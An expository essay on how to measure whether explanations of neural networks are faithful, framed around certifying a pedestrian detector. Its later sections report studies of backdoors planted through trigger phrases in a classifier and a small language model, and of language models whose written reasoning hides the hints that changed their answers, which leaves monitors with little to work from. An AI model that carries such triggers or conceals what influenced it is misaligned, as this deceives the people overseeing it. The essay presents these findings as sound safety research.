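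Infidelity does not settle the conflict. The explanation can be written as the attribution $(1, 0)$, and a tester can remove one feature at a time, each equally often. The attribution predicts that the output falls by 1 when the head is removed and stays the same when the legs are removed. For the OR detector, neither removal changes the output, so the prediction is wrong about the head. For the AND detector, each removal reduces the output by 1, so the prediction is wrong about the legs. Infidelity is one half in both cases.

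The best attribution also depends on which changes the tester tries. With single removals, the best attribution for the OR detector is $(0,0)$, which suggests that neither the head nor the legs matter. If the tester removes both at once, the output falls by 1, so $(0,0)$ has an infidelity of 1 and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ has an infidelity of 0.

The OR detector is clearly better for an emergency brake because it can find a pedestrian whose legs are hidden behind a parked car or outside the frame. But any explanation of this detector that names a single body part gets the worst comprehensiveness score, so a low score may reflect useful redundancy in the detector rather than a fault in the explanation.

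### Does the setting decide which measure is right?

Shanklin and colleagues divide a faithfulness measure into three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. The assessment rule determines which response counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. Infidelity, for example, uses random changes as comparisons, the squared error of the prediction as its assessment rule, and the mean as its aggregation. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

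They also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The proof is a single example with four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three attributions compete, and the rationale is always the two features with the highest scores:

| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
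|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | features 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution scores best on each measure. The one that perfectly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own has the worst sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because features 1 and 2 do little without the others. The example has no noise or strange behaviour, and adding a feature never lowers the score. It proves that rankings can reverse between measures, but not how often this happens with real networks.

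Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such conflicts. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might agree on the idea but fill in its details differently, or they might be measuring the same quantity imperfectly. Shanklin and colleagues think that differences in detail explain most of the conflict. They argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and that only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate. A list of important features is not a definite claim until somebody says what the list is for. Researchers therefore need to justify their choice of measure by the setting, which includes the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

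US lenders who turn down an applicant must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation requires that these "accurately describe the factors actually considered". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons by Shapley values, calculated against a reference applicant whom the bank would approve. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries.

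This result is bad for the applicant because correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the figure for credit use is a clerical error, the applicant has no reason to check it, since the notice doesn't mention it. The bank could rank factors by the effect of changing each one alone, but this fails in the OR case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes none of the penalty to either factor.

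Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports using a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. They do not settle how to divide joint effects, and they leave the assessment rule and the aggregation for later work. So even where regulators have specified what the explanation should do, the setting narrows the choices but does not settle all of them.

SMIRK's developers could still make some progress with this approach. If they claim that the detector can recognise a body against any background, they should test a version of sufficiency by keeping the pedestrian and varying everything else. If they claim that the detector does not depend on the shadow, they should remove the shadow and check that the confidence stays the same. In both cases they should choose the measure before they see any results, as they should with the list of acceptable features.

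### Or are the measures unreliable?

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, blame the measures. They argue that a good measure should give a perfect score to an explanation known to be perfect, and they used decision trees to test whether measures do this. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, here about the brightness of single pixels, so anyone can see which pixels it used. The trees scored pictures of circles, squares and crosses from two collections of 52,000 pictures each, one with black backgrounds and the other with textured backgrounds.

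Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested four measures of faithfulness on perfect explanations, and none gave them a perfect score. They take 1 as the perfect score for three of the measures. Faithfulness correlation averaged 0.79 on black backgrounds and 0.30 on textured ones, faithfulness estimate averaged 0.78 and 0.49, and region perturbation averaged 0.22 and 0.23. Infidelity, which should have been 0, averaged about 6 on black backgrounds and about 86 million on textured ones. They conclude that current measures are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

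Some of this evidence fits the account by Shanklin and colleagues just as well. The trees reveal which pixels they used, but the measures also require a value for how much each pixel matters. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues took this value from the tree's training, and it reflects how well each question sorted the training pictures. It does not predict how far the output moves when a pixel changes, which is the prediction that infidelity tests. Region perturbation has a different problem. Its best possible value depends on the model and need not be 1, because it is the average fall in output as the tester destroys the highest-ranked regions.

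With textured backgrounds, faithfulness correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.30, although the question, the measure, the type of model and the way of constructing the explanation stayed the same. The measure itself therefore seems to be at fault. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) found a similar weakness in image networks, where the measures ranked explainers inconsistently from one image to the next.

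Both accounts are therefore partly right, but they apply to different conflicts. The OR and AND detectors involve no measurement error, so better instruments would not remove their conflicting scores. An unstable score from a single measure is a defect whatever the setting. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses "reliability" for consistent results and "validity" for measuring what one means to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. A safety case needs both, so the developers would have to show that their measure fits the claim and gives stable results on their images.

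### The problem with deleting features

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suspect that the measures are less reliable because of how they delete features. Filling a deleted patch with, say, plain grey often produces an image unlike any in the training data. If the detector's confidence then falls, the cause may be the loss of a feature it relied on or the grey patch itself. A black patch looks fairly natural on a black background, which may explain why the measures did better there.

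Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their first network correctly classified 76.68 percent of ordinary test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

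Their method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), builds on this result. The tester computes an attribution for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, trains new networks from scratch on the damaged images, and measures their accuracy. If the attribution found the important pixels, the new networks should do badly. Hooker and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information, and ranked the 12 useless features first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

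In ROAR tests on real photographs, gradient maps, integrated gradients and a related method called guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only two methods, which combine many gradient maps of noisy copies of the image, clearly beat chance.

But retraining changes the model under test. Hooker and colleagues concede this, and argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the deleted pixels. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines for attributions, objects that ROAR gives more information about which features matter in the dataset than about any particular network. This matters because a safety case has to cover the particular detector installed in the car.

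Suppose SMIRK's detector relies on a spurious feature, the pedestrian's shadow, and a faithful attribution highlights it. The tester deletes the shadow and trains a new detector, which learns to use heads and legs instead and is just as accurate. ROAR therefore gives a bad score to the explanation that would have exposed the fault. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and recommend deleting more and more pixels to see when it does. That would show that the images contain several usable features, but not which of them the original detector used.

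The new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If the deleted pixels are always the pedestrian's, they leave a pedestrian-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognize.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring finished attribution maps improved their ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections. On ROAD, a later variant of the benchmark, blurring improved scores in 78 of 81. Blurring uses only the map, so the scores improved without any new information about the model.

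The reason seems to be the shape of the holes. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, retrained networks still identified 71 percent of the birds. When they removed half as one randomly placed rectangle, retrained networks identified 28 percent. A blurred map produces holes more like the rectangle, which remove more of the information needed to identify the bird, wherever they are. Grad-CAM's maps are already blurry, so a good ROAR score for Grad-CAM may be weak evidence that it is faithful.

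SMIRK's images come from a simulator, so its developers could render a scene again without the shadow, or with the legs behind a wall, instead of painting over pixels. This isn't possible with ordinary photographs. The re-rendered images would resemble the training data much more closely than painted-over ones, without any change to the detector. The method works only for features that the simulator can change separately, which excludes quirks in how the simulator draws images.

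### When explainers disagree

Two explainers can produce different explanations of the same prediction, which is a separate problem from two faithfulness measures disagreeing about one explanation. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explainers on a prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees worried less about the exact scores than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

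Krishna and colleagues then compared six explainers on tables of personal data, news texts and photographs. For a network that sorts news by topic, they compared the 11 words that each explainer ranked as most important. Most pairs of explainers gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of these words. An average text had about 44 words, so two random rankings would agree at about one rank in 44. The explainers agreed more often than that, but still too rarely for an engineer to treat their lists as the same account of the network.

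For photographs, agreement between methods varied widely. LIME and a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP ranked patches of the image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 when ranking individual pixels. Some of this difference may come from ranking pixels instead of patches, because neighbouring pixels are nearly interchangeable.

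LIME and KernelSHAP also work in much the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is faithful. Two explainers can disagree without either being wrong. For the OR detector, removing one feature at a time gives the head and the legs a score of 0 each, while the Shapley value gives them a half each. Each method correctly computes a different quantity, and the difficulty for a safety engineer is deciding which one is relevant to the safety claim.

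Practitioners rarely do this. Krishna and colleagues showed some of them pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on and how they settled such conflicts in their own work. In 86 percent of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as going with a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses SHAP throughout to compare different models that make the same predictions, and finds that their attributions can differ. It also cites earlier work in which SHAP and integrated gradients gave different results after researchers retrained the same type of network from another random starting point. These differences might be faithful, since two detectors can agree on every test image while one relies on legs and the other on shadows. If so, developers who retrain a detector would need to produce new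 explanations for it rather than reuse the old heat maps.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explainers agree about it more often. This might produce a simpler model that is easier to explain, but agreement alone should not reassure a certifier, because two explainers can agree and both be wrong. Training for agreement also means developers can no longer rely on disagreement as a warning sign.

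### Explanations in words

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, often very plausibly, but the faithfulness of these explanations is no easier to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an "open validation problem", because researchers rely on indirect tests whose conclusions vary between tasks and models.

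Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two such tests to explanations by four fairly small or older models. The first test combines three checks into one score. These are whether the model can use the explanation to answer questions about it, whether the model changes its answer when given a version rewritten to support a different answer, and whether the model detects that information is missing after the tester removes the words it had identified as important. The second test uses only rewriting. The model edits its explanation to support a different answer, and the explanation counts as faithful if the model switches to that answer when it is given the edited text in a new session.

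On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense, the two tests gave opposite results for 48 percent of the explanations. The figure ranged from 36 to 54 percent depending on the model, and averaged 50 percent over all six datasets. Two coin tosses would also differ half the time, though the comparison is rough because the tests do not classify equal shares of explanations as faithful. Still, this is poor agreement for tests that share one of their main components.

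The cutoff accounts for some of the disagreement. Dhaini and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if its composite score, which runs from 0 to 1, reached the 75th percentile for its dataset. This should select about a quarter of the explanations. But on ECQA, an average of 104 out of about 310, or about a third, passed the composite test and failed the rewriting test, and that excludes any that passed both. Many explanations probably tied at the cutoff, so a slightly stricter rule could have changed the disagreement rate considerably.

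Chance and cutoffs do not explain all the disagreement. On school mathematics problems, nearly all the conflicts for all four models involved explanations that passed the composite score but failed the rewriting test. On questions about cause and effect, the opposite was more common for three of the four. Dhaini and colleagues advise treating disagreement as measurement uncertainty and reporting it. Sarpong and Commey similarly recommend using several different measures for attributions and reporting where they conflict. This is sensible as long as nobody averages the results, since "the head was enough" and "the head was necessary" are different claims and an average would measure neither.

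It is also doubtful that the rewriting test measures faithfulness, which concerns how the model arrived at its original answer. The test shows whether a model follows an explanation it is given. A model that always gave the answer supported by the text in its input would pass with every explanation, including ones unrelated to its original answer.

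## Whether explanations reveal a faulty model

Even a faithful explanation is useless to a certifier if it would look the same for an unsafe model. If faulty and sound detectors produce the same heat maps, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and the heat maps don't change the odds that the safety claim is true.

Ordinary test scores have the same weakness. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that test images often contain the same spurious feature as the training images, so a network that relies on the feature stays accurate until it is used where the feature is missing. A detector that relied on a quirk of SMIRK's simulator could therefore pass every test.

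### Two detectors with identical test results

The best argument for explanations is a mathematical one. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that two models can agree on every test of sampled predictions and still behave very differently once conditions change. Their proof builds such a pair. It starts with a sound model that computes a score $s(x)$, and a feature $v$ that is 0 in every input the testers might draw. The faulty model is a copy with one extra term:

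$$s'(x) = s(x) + W\,v(x)$$

The weight $W$ can be arbitrarily large. During testing $v$ is 0, so the extra term is 0 and the two models produce the same output for every input. Testers therefore measure the same accuracy, the same calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right), and the same value for anything else computed from the inputs, outputs and correct answers. In use, some inputs have $v = 1$, which changes the faulty model's score by $W$ and can reverse its decision.

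For the pedestrian detector, let $v$ be 1 if the pedestrian is pushing a bicycle, and suppose the simulator contains no bicycles. With a large negative $W$, the faulty detector finds the same pedestrians as the sound one in all 208,884 verification images, but on a real road it misses every pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

Shakhovska and colleagues checked the construction on a small artificial problem. Both models were 82.4 percent accurate in testing. Once $v$ became active, the sound model kept that accuracy and the faulty model's fell to 40.9 percent. The result also holds if $v$ varies slightly during testing, because the test results then differ only slightly.

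The proof shows that such pairs can exist but doesn't show that they are common. Nothing in ordinary training would lead a model to attach a large weight to a feature that is always 0. But an attacker could plant such a weight, and a model could learn one from a feature that occurs in the training data but not in the test data. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect such a fault from a sample of predictions, and that a certifier needs evidence about how the model reaches its decisions.

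### Which explanations expose the hidden feature

It is tempting to read this as a proof that safety cases need explainers. But the theorem asks for access to the model's workings, and many explainers make poor use of that access. Here is the score that four common methods give to $v$ when they explain the faulty model's output on a test input:

| Method | Score of $v$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $W$ |
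| Gradient times input | $W \times 0 = 0$ |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with $v = 0$ | $(0 - 0) \times W = 0$ |
| Shapley value, absent features filled in from test data | $W \times (0 - 0) = 0$ |

Only the raw gradient reveals the fault. The other methods multiply the weight by the feature's value, or by the difference between that value and a reference value, and for $v$ the result is always 0. The formula for Shapley values that Shakhovska and colleagues use for their own linear models also gives 0, because it multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average, and the average of $v$ in the test data is 0. A developer who ran SHAP this way on every test input would get identical explanations for the sound model and the faulty one.

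The gradient reveals the extra term only because the term is linear. Suppose the term were $W \max(0, v - 0.5)$, which a single unit of a neural network can compute. Its slope at $v = 0$ is zero, so the gradient does not reveal it either, but the score still changes by $W/2$ when $v$ reaches 1. Images add another difficulty because a bicycle is a pattern across thousands of pixels, so a gradient map has no entry for "bicycle" whose size could make an engineer suspicious.

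Shakhovska and colleagues measure the difference between the two models with a fidelity score:

$$F = 1 - D(\varphi, \varphi_0)$$

Here $\varphi$ lists the average size of the model's gradient for each feature, $\varphi_0$ is a reference list, and $D$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 when the two lists have the same proportions. The gradient describes the faulty model correctly, and $F$ is low because that model differs from the reference. $F$ therefore does not measure faithfulness in the sense of the previous section.

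The score therefore requires a reference profile that the developers already trust, but if they had a detector known to be sound from which to get one, they would install that detector. The proof also requires reference inputs that vary every feature, including $v$. Such inputs would reveal the fault in even the version with a threshold, but a developer who has them can see the detector fail by running it on them.

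For the same reason, the theorem leaves room for testing closed systems. Shakhovska and colleagues say that certifiers cannot rule out these faults in advance if a vendor withholds the model's weights, "under the theorem's information constraints". Those constraints limit the certifier to inputs drawn from test conditions. A certifier who may submit any input can add a bicycle to the picture without seeing the weights, although it is hard to think of the right object to add.

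### Did the explanations give a warning in practice?

Shakhovska and colleagues also planted a fault in a model trained on real data, a simple linear classifier that predicts from the text of a Telegram message whether people will forward it widely. They inserted a rare phrase into up to 80 percent of the widely forwarded training messages, then appended it to other messages. The model wrongly classified 88 percent of these as widely forwarded, compared with 28 percent for a model trained without the phrase.

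Accuracy on validation data that contained the phrase rose from 73 to 89 percent, so the model seemed to be improving. The only warning sign was that the distance between its attribution profile and the reference rose from 0.098 to 0.177. But Shakhovska and colleagues set the limit for this distance at 0.20, so the model would have passed at every strength of attack. The distance was also 0.18 without any attack when they trained the model on 2,400 messages instead of 4,000.

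They repeated the attack on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and explained its outputs with integrated gradients. When 20 percent of the messages in one class contained the phrase, the attack worked 99 percent of the time. The explanations of clean messages did not reveal the attack, because the phrase was absent from those messages and could not receive a score.

The paper also proposes a runtime monitor that estimates how unreliable a model has become without knowing the correct answers. The design combines the drift of the inputs, the change in the attribution profile and the model's uncertainty. The monitor's readings had a rank correlation with the true error of 0.60 for the Telegram model and 0.90 for a similar model of Reddit posts, where 1 means that readings and errors put the time periods in the same order. Each correlation rests on only five periods, which in random order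 would reach 0.60 or more about 17 percent of the time and 0.90 or more about 4 percent. The published readings also use only the model's average uncertainty, which comes from its predictions, so these correlations are no evidence that explanations reveal a faulty model.

In a separate analysis, the prediction signals alone accounted for 57 percent of the variation in error for Reddit and 74.8 percent for Telegram. Adding the explanation signals raised the share to 67 percent for Reddit, but only to 75.5 percent for Telegram. The explanation signals may add something, but how much seems to depend heavily on the data.

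### Explaining a network with random weights

Another test is to break a network on purpose and see whether the explanation changes. In 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, proposed two ways to do this. The first and cruder check replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the second trains the network on shuffled labels. Sarpong and Commey recount that guided backpropagation failed the first check because its heat maps looked much the same after the weights were randomized. Such maps mostly reflect the input image rather than what the network has learned.

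Researchers still find explanation methods whose maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and compared the maps before and after. For one method, SplitLRP, the similarity was about 0.99 on one measure and 1.00 on another, where 1 means no change. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports that its own method's maps do change. The check was worth running because those maps look very much like outlines of objects. Across 100 photographs, the regions highlighted before and after full randomisation shared only about 4 percent of their combined area.

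The details of the check are in dispute. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists several later revisions, including one that averages over noisy copies of the input, and *Hidden Monotonicity* acknowledges criticism of randomising from the last layer backwards. Whichever version is used, a failure matters more to a safety case than a pass. An explainer that cannot distinguish a working pedestrian detector from one with random weights should not be in a safety case. But a detector with random weights would find nobody, which any test drive would show, and an explainer that passes the check may still miss the fault in a detector that works perfectly except near bicycles.

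### Networks with a planted spurious feature

A harder check uses networks that perform well for a bad reason. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, every X-ray of a child before puberty had a hospital tag.

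They then confirmed that each network had learned to rely on the mark. They took unmarked images that the network did not assign to the marked class, added the mark, and counted how many switched to that class. A network counted as faulty if more than 85 percent switched, and as sound only if fewer than 10 percent switched for every mark and class.

When the researchers knew about the tag and explained images that contained it, the heat maps of faulty networks highlighted it, but so did the heat maps of sound networks. The following figures are visual similarity scores between each heat map for the dog photographs and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and two random images score close to 0.

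| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Sound, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The plain gradient gave the sound network a slightly higher score than the faulty one. The methods did better on the X-rays of hands, where integrated gradients scored 0.67 for the faulty network and 0.46 for the sound one. Guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation check, had the highest scores for faulty networks on all three tasks, but it also gave the most false alarms. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight.

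An engineer who has never heard of the tag is in a worse position, because they may only look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps of faulty and sound networks on such images and concluded that the methods do not reveal the fault. However, for three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the heat maps did differ. But two sound networks might differ as much, and an engineer with one network has no sound one to compare it with. In any case, a heat map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag.

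Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it gave no false positives for sound networks. It did not detect the blur, and it cannot find a concept that nobody tests for.

In the same study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use. People who saw no explanations gave the faulty network a median of 4. Among those who had not been warned about spurious features, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median to 3, the middle of the scale. With a warning, only the TCAV group's median fell to 2. SmoothGrad users without a warning rated the sound network higher than the faulty one, at 4, so the heat maps may have helped a little. Users who saw the most influential training images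 gave both networks a 3.

Other researchers have disputed the pessimistic conclusion or tried to improve on the methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) introduces a score for comparing all types of explainer on this task, and argues that some of them may detect unknown spurious features. *Hide and Seek* (2026) takes a promising approach that doesn't require finding the shortcut: it measures how much a network still relies on a list of legitimate concepts. As the share of images with a planted shortcut rose from 0 to 100 percent, the scores of the legitimate concepts fell along with the network's real ability. The correlation was 0.85 on one image collection and 0.82 on another, and none of three rival variants tracked the network's ability this well on both.

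With this method, the engineer needs to know what a good network should use, but does not need to guess the shortcut. However, the correlation comes from comparing eleven networks with known amounts of the fault. SMIRK's developers have only one detector, and would still need to know how low a score for "legs" is too low. The planted faults are also unusually strong. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), a study of text classifiers, criticizes earlier work of this kind for covering only extreme shortcuts. A detector that relies slightly on shadows, and only at noon, might be much harder to identify as faulty.

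### The same score for opposite behaviour

Attributions can miss faults for a mathematical reason, illustrated here by two detectors that respond to the brightness of a pedestrian's coat, measured from 0 for black to 1 for white. Detector A's confidence rises steadily from 0.4 for a black coat to 0.9 for a white one. Detector B's confidence rises from 0.4 for black to 1.0 for medium grey, then falls to 0.9 for white.

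Suppose we explain the detection of a pedestrian in a white coat, using a black coat as the baseline. For both detectors, integrated gradients and the Shapley value give brightness a score of $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$. But if the coat gets slightly dirty, A's confidence falls and B's rises. The score can't show which of these will happen, because it has to equal the total difference from the baseline, and that difference depends on the detector's behaviour far from white.

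*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalises this to every attribution method that has two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, and their supporters often cite this as an advantage.

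Suppose an engineer uses one feature's score to decide whether the model depends on that feature near a given input. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models that do depend on it, that the engineer notices. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models that do not, that the engineer correctly clears the model. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

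which is no better than tossing a coin. A rule that catches every dependent model at least 95 percent of the time must also raise a false alarm on some innocent model at least 95 percent of the time.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the small range the engineer is asking about, as a black baseline does for a white coat. Second, the possible models must be varied enough to combine any behaviour near the input with suitable straight-line pieces elsewhere. The second assumption holds for neural networks of reasonable size but not for linear models, whose scores are reliable.

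This is a worst-case result, so it may not apply to the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked the predictions by changing the feature and running the network. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method performed at about chance level. The image tests treated single pixels as features. Engineers reading heat maps don't draw conclusions from one pixel, so these tests are harsher than normal use.

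The theorem does not apply to the gradient for very small changes, because the gradient does not depend on the baseline. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times. For example, SMIRK's developers could render the same pedestrian in twenty shades of coat and plot the detector's confidence. This measures the coat's effect directly, without an explainer, but someone must first suspect that the coat's shade matters.

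Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They consider all the models that would have given the observed prediction, and call an explanation uninformative if it doesn't narrow down how these models could behave on other inputs. They prove that, for tabular data, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. In these cases, any finite number of explanations, even 300, is also uninformative.

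The same explanations become informative once the model is known to be simple enough. For SHAP, a limit on the depth of the tree is enough. Gradients require a limit on how steep the function is and how sharply it can bend, because the slope at one point then restricts the output nearby. This suggests that SMIRK's developers should establish how quickly the detector's confidence can change before they draw conclusions from gradients. They would have to prove this by other means, because the explanation alone cannot establish it.

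### Small changes in the input

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, the random seed or the explainer's settings change slightly. An unstable heat map is a nuisance in a safety case, because two nearly identical video frames might support different conclusions about the detector. To measure it, a tester can compare the explanation $E$ of an input $x$ with the explanation of a slightly altered copy $x'$:

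$$r(x, x') = \frac{\lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert}{\lVert x' - x \rVert}$$

Shakhovska and colleagues suggest taking the upper tail of this ratio over many altered copies of the input. A high value means that a tiny alteration can greatly change the explanation.

But a high ratio does not show that anything is wrong. The earlier example of a detector outputs the smaller of two inputs, here the visibility of the head and of the legs. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input. If the two inputs change from 0.50 and 0.51 to 0.51 and 0.50, the output stays the same, but all the credit moves from the head to the legs, and the ratio is 50. The Shapley value still splits the credit equally, so its ratio is 0. Integrated gradients is unstable here because the detector itself switches from one body part to the other.

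An explanation method can be stable without being good. A program that drew the same map for every image would be perfectly stable but would reveal nothing about the network. SplitLRP's maps hardly changed when the network's last layers were randomized, though they should have changed with the network.

Most of the stability results that Shakhovska and colleagues report concern changes to the model. When they cut the training data for the Telegram model from 4,000 messages to 300, the distance between its attribution profile and the reference rose from 0.13 to 0.33. Accuracy also fell from 87 to 72 percent, so a simple accuracy test would have revealed the problem. The compression result is more useful. After they deleted the smallest 70 percent of the model's weights, the profile had moved by 0.26, beyond their limit of 0.20, but their main prediction-based check still passed. Developers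 often shrink networks to fit the computer in a car, and they could use a check of this kind to decide when to test the smaller network more thoroughly.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that some instability in feature rankings is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. Heads and legs nearly always appear together, so one detector might rely mainly on heads and another, equally good, mainly on legs. Rankings that are faithful to both detectors must then differ, and using the same ranking for both would be wrong about one of them. The only other option is to leave the two features unranked. A change in explanations after retraining is therefore a poor sign of a fault on its own.

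### Planted hints in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People use this reasoning as a post-hoc explanation, although strictly it isn't one, because it comes before the answer. Researchers can plant a cause here too, by asking a model a multiple-choice question and then repeating it with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning cites the hint as a reason for the answer.

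In early tests, models' reasoning usually did not disclose the hint that had changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 disclosure rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models disclosed it 69.7 percent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

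Disclosure rates depend partly on how they are measured, so this should not be read as a steady improvement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in the new test, nearly twice its earlier figure, but Young suggests that his more explicit hints and broader definition of disclosure explain much of the difference. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3 percent with one automated judge and 98.9 percent with another procedure. Rates also varied with the kind of hint. Models disclosed 79.4 percent of hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5 percent of hints about what the model had supposedly answered before.

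People who read only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning traces but in only 28.6 percent of their answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, moved the test closer to how people use models as agents. Their cues reveal the user's preferences, for example that the user is politically conservative. Some cues are in the user's message, and others are in a document returned by a tool. Some state the preference outright, while others are raw emails or browsing records that the model must infer it from. The researchers counted a case as disclosed only if the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than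 requiring it to mention the cue.

All 15 models, again with public weights, disclosed the cue less often when it came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between the tool and the user's message. This is a problem for safety because a fault in an agent may well come from a document that no person has read.

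Gema and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning helps a monitor detect tailored answers. The monitor, a second model called GPT-5.6-Luna, scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the reasoning improved this score by at most 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the cue came through a tool. The monitor detected tailored answers almost entirely from the conversation and the answer. A weaker monitor gained slightly more from the reasoning, but still less than 0.03.

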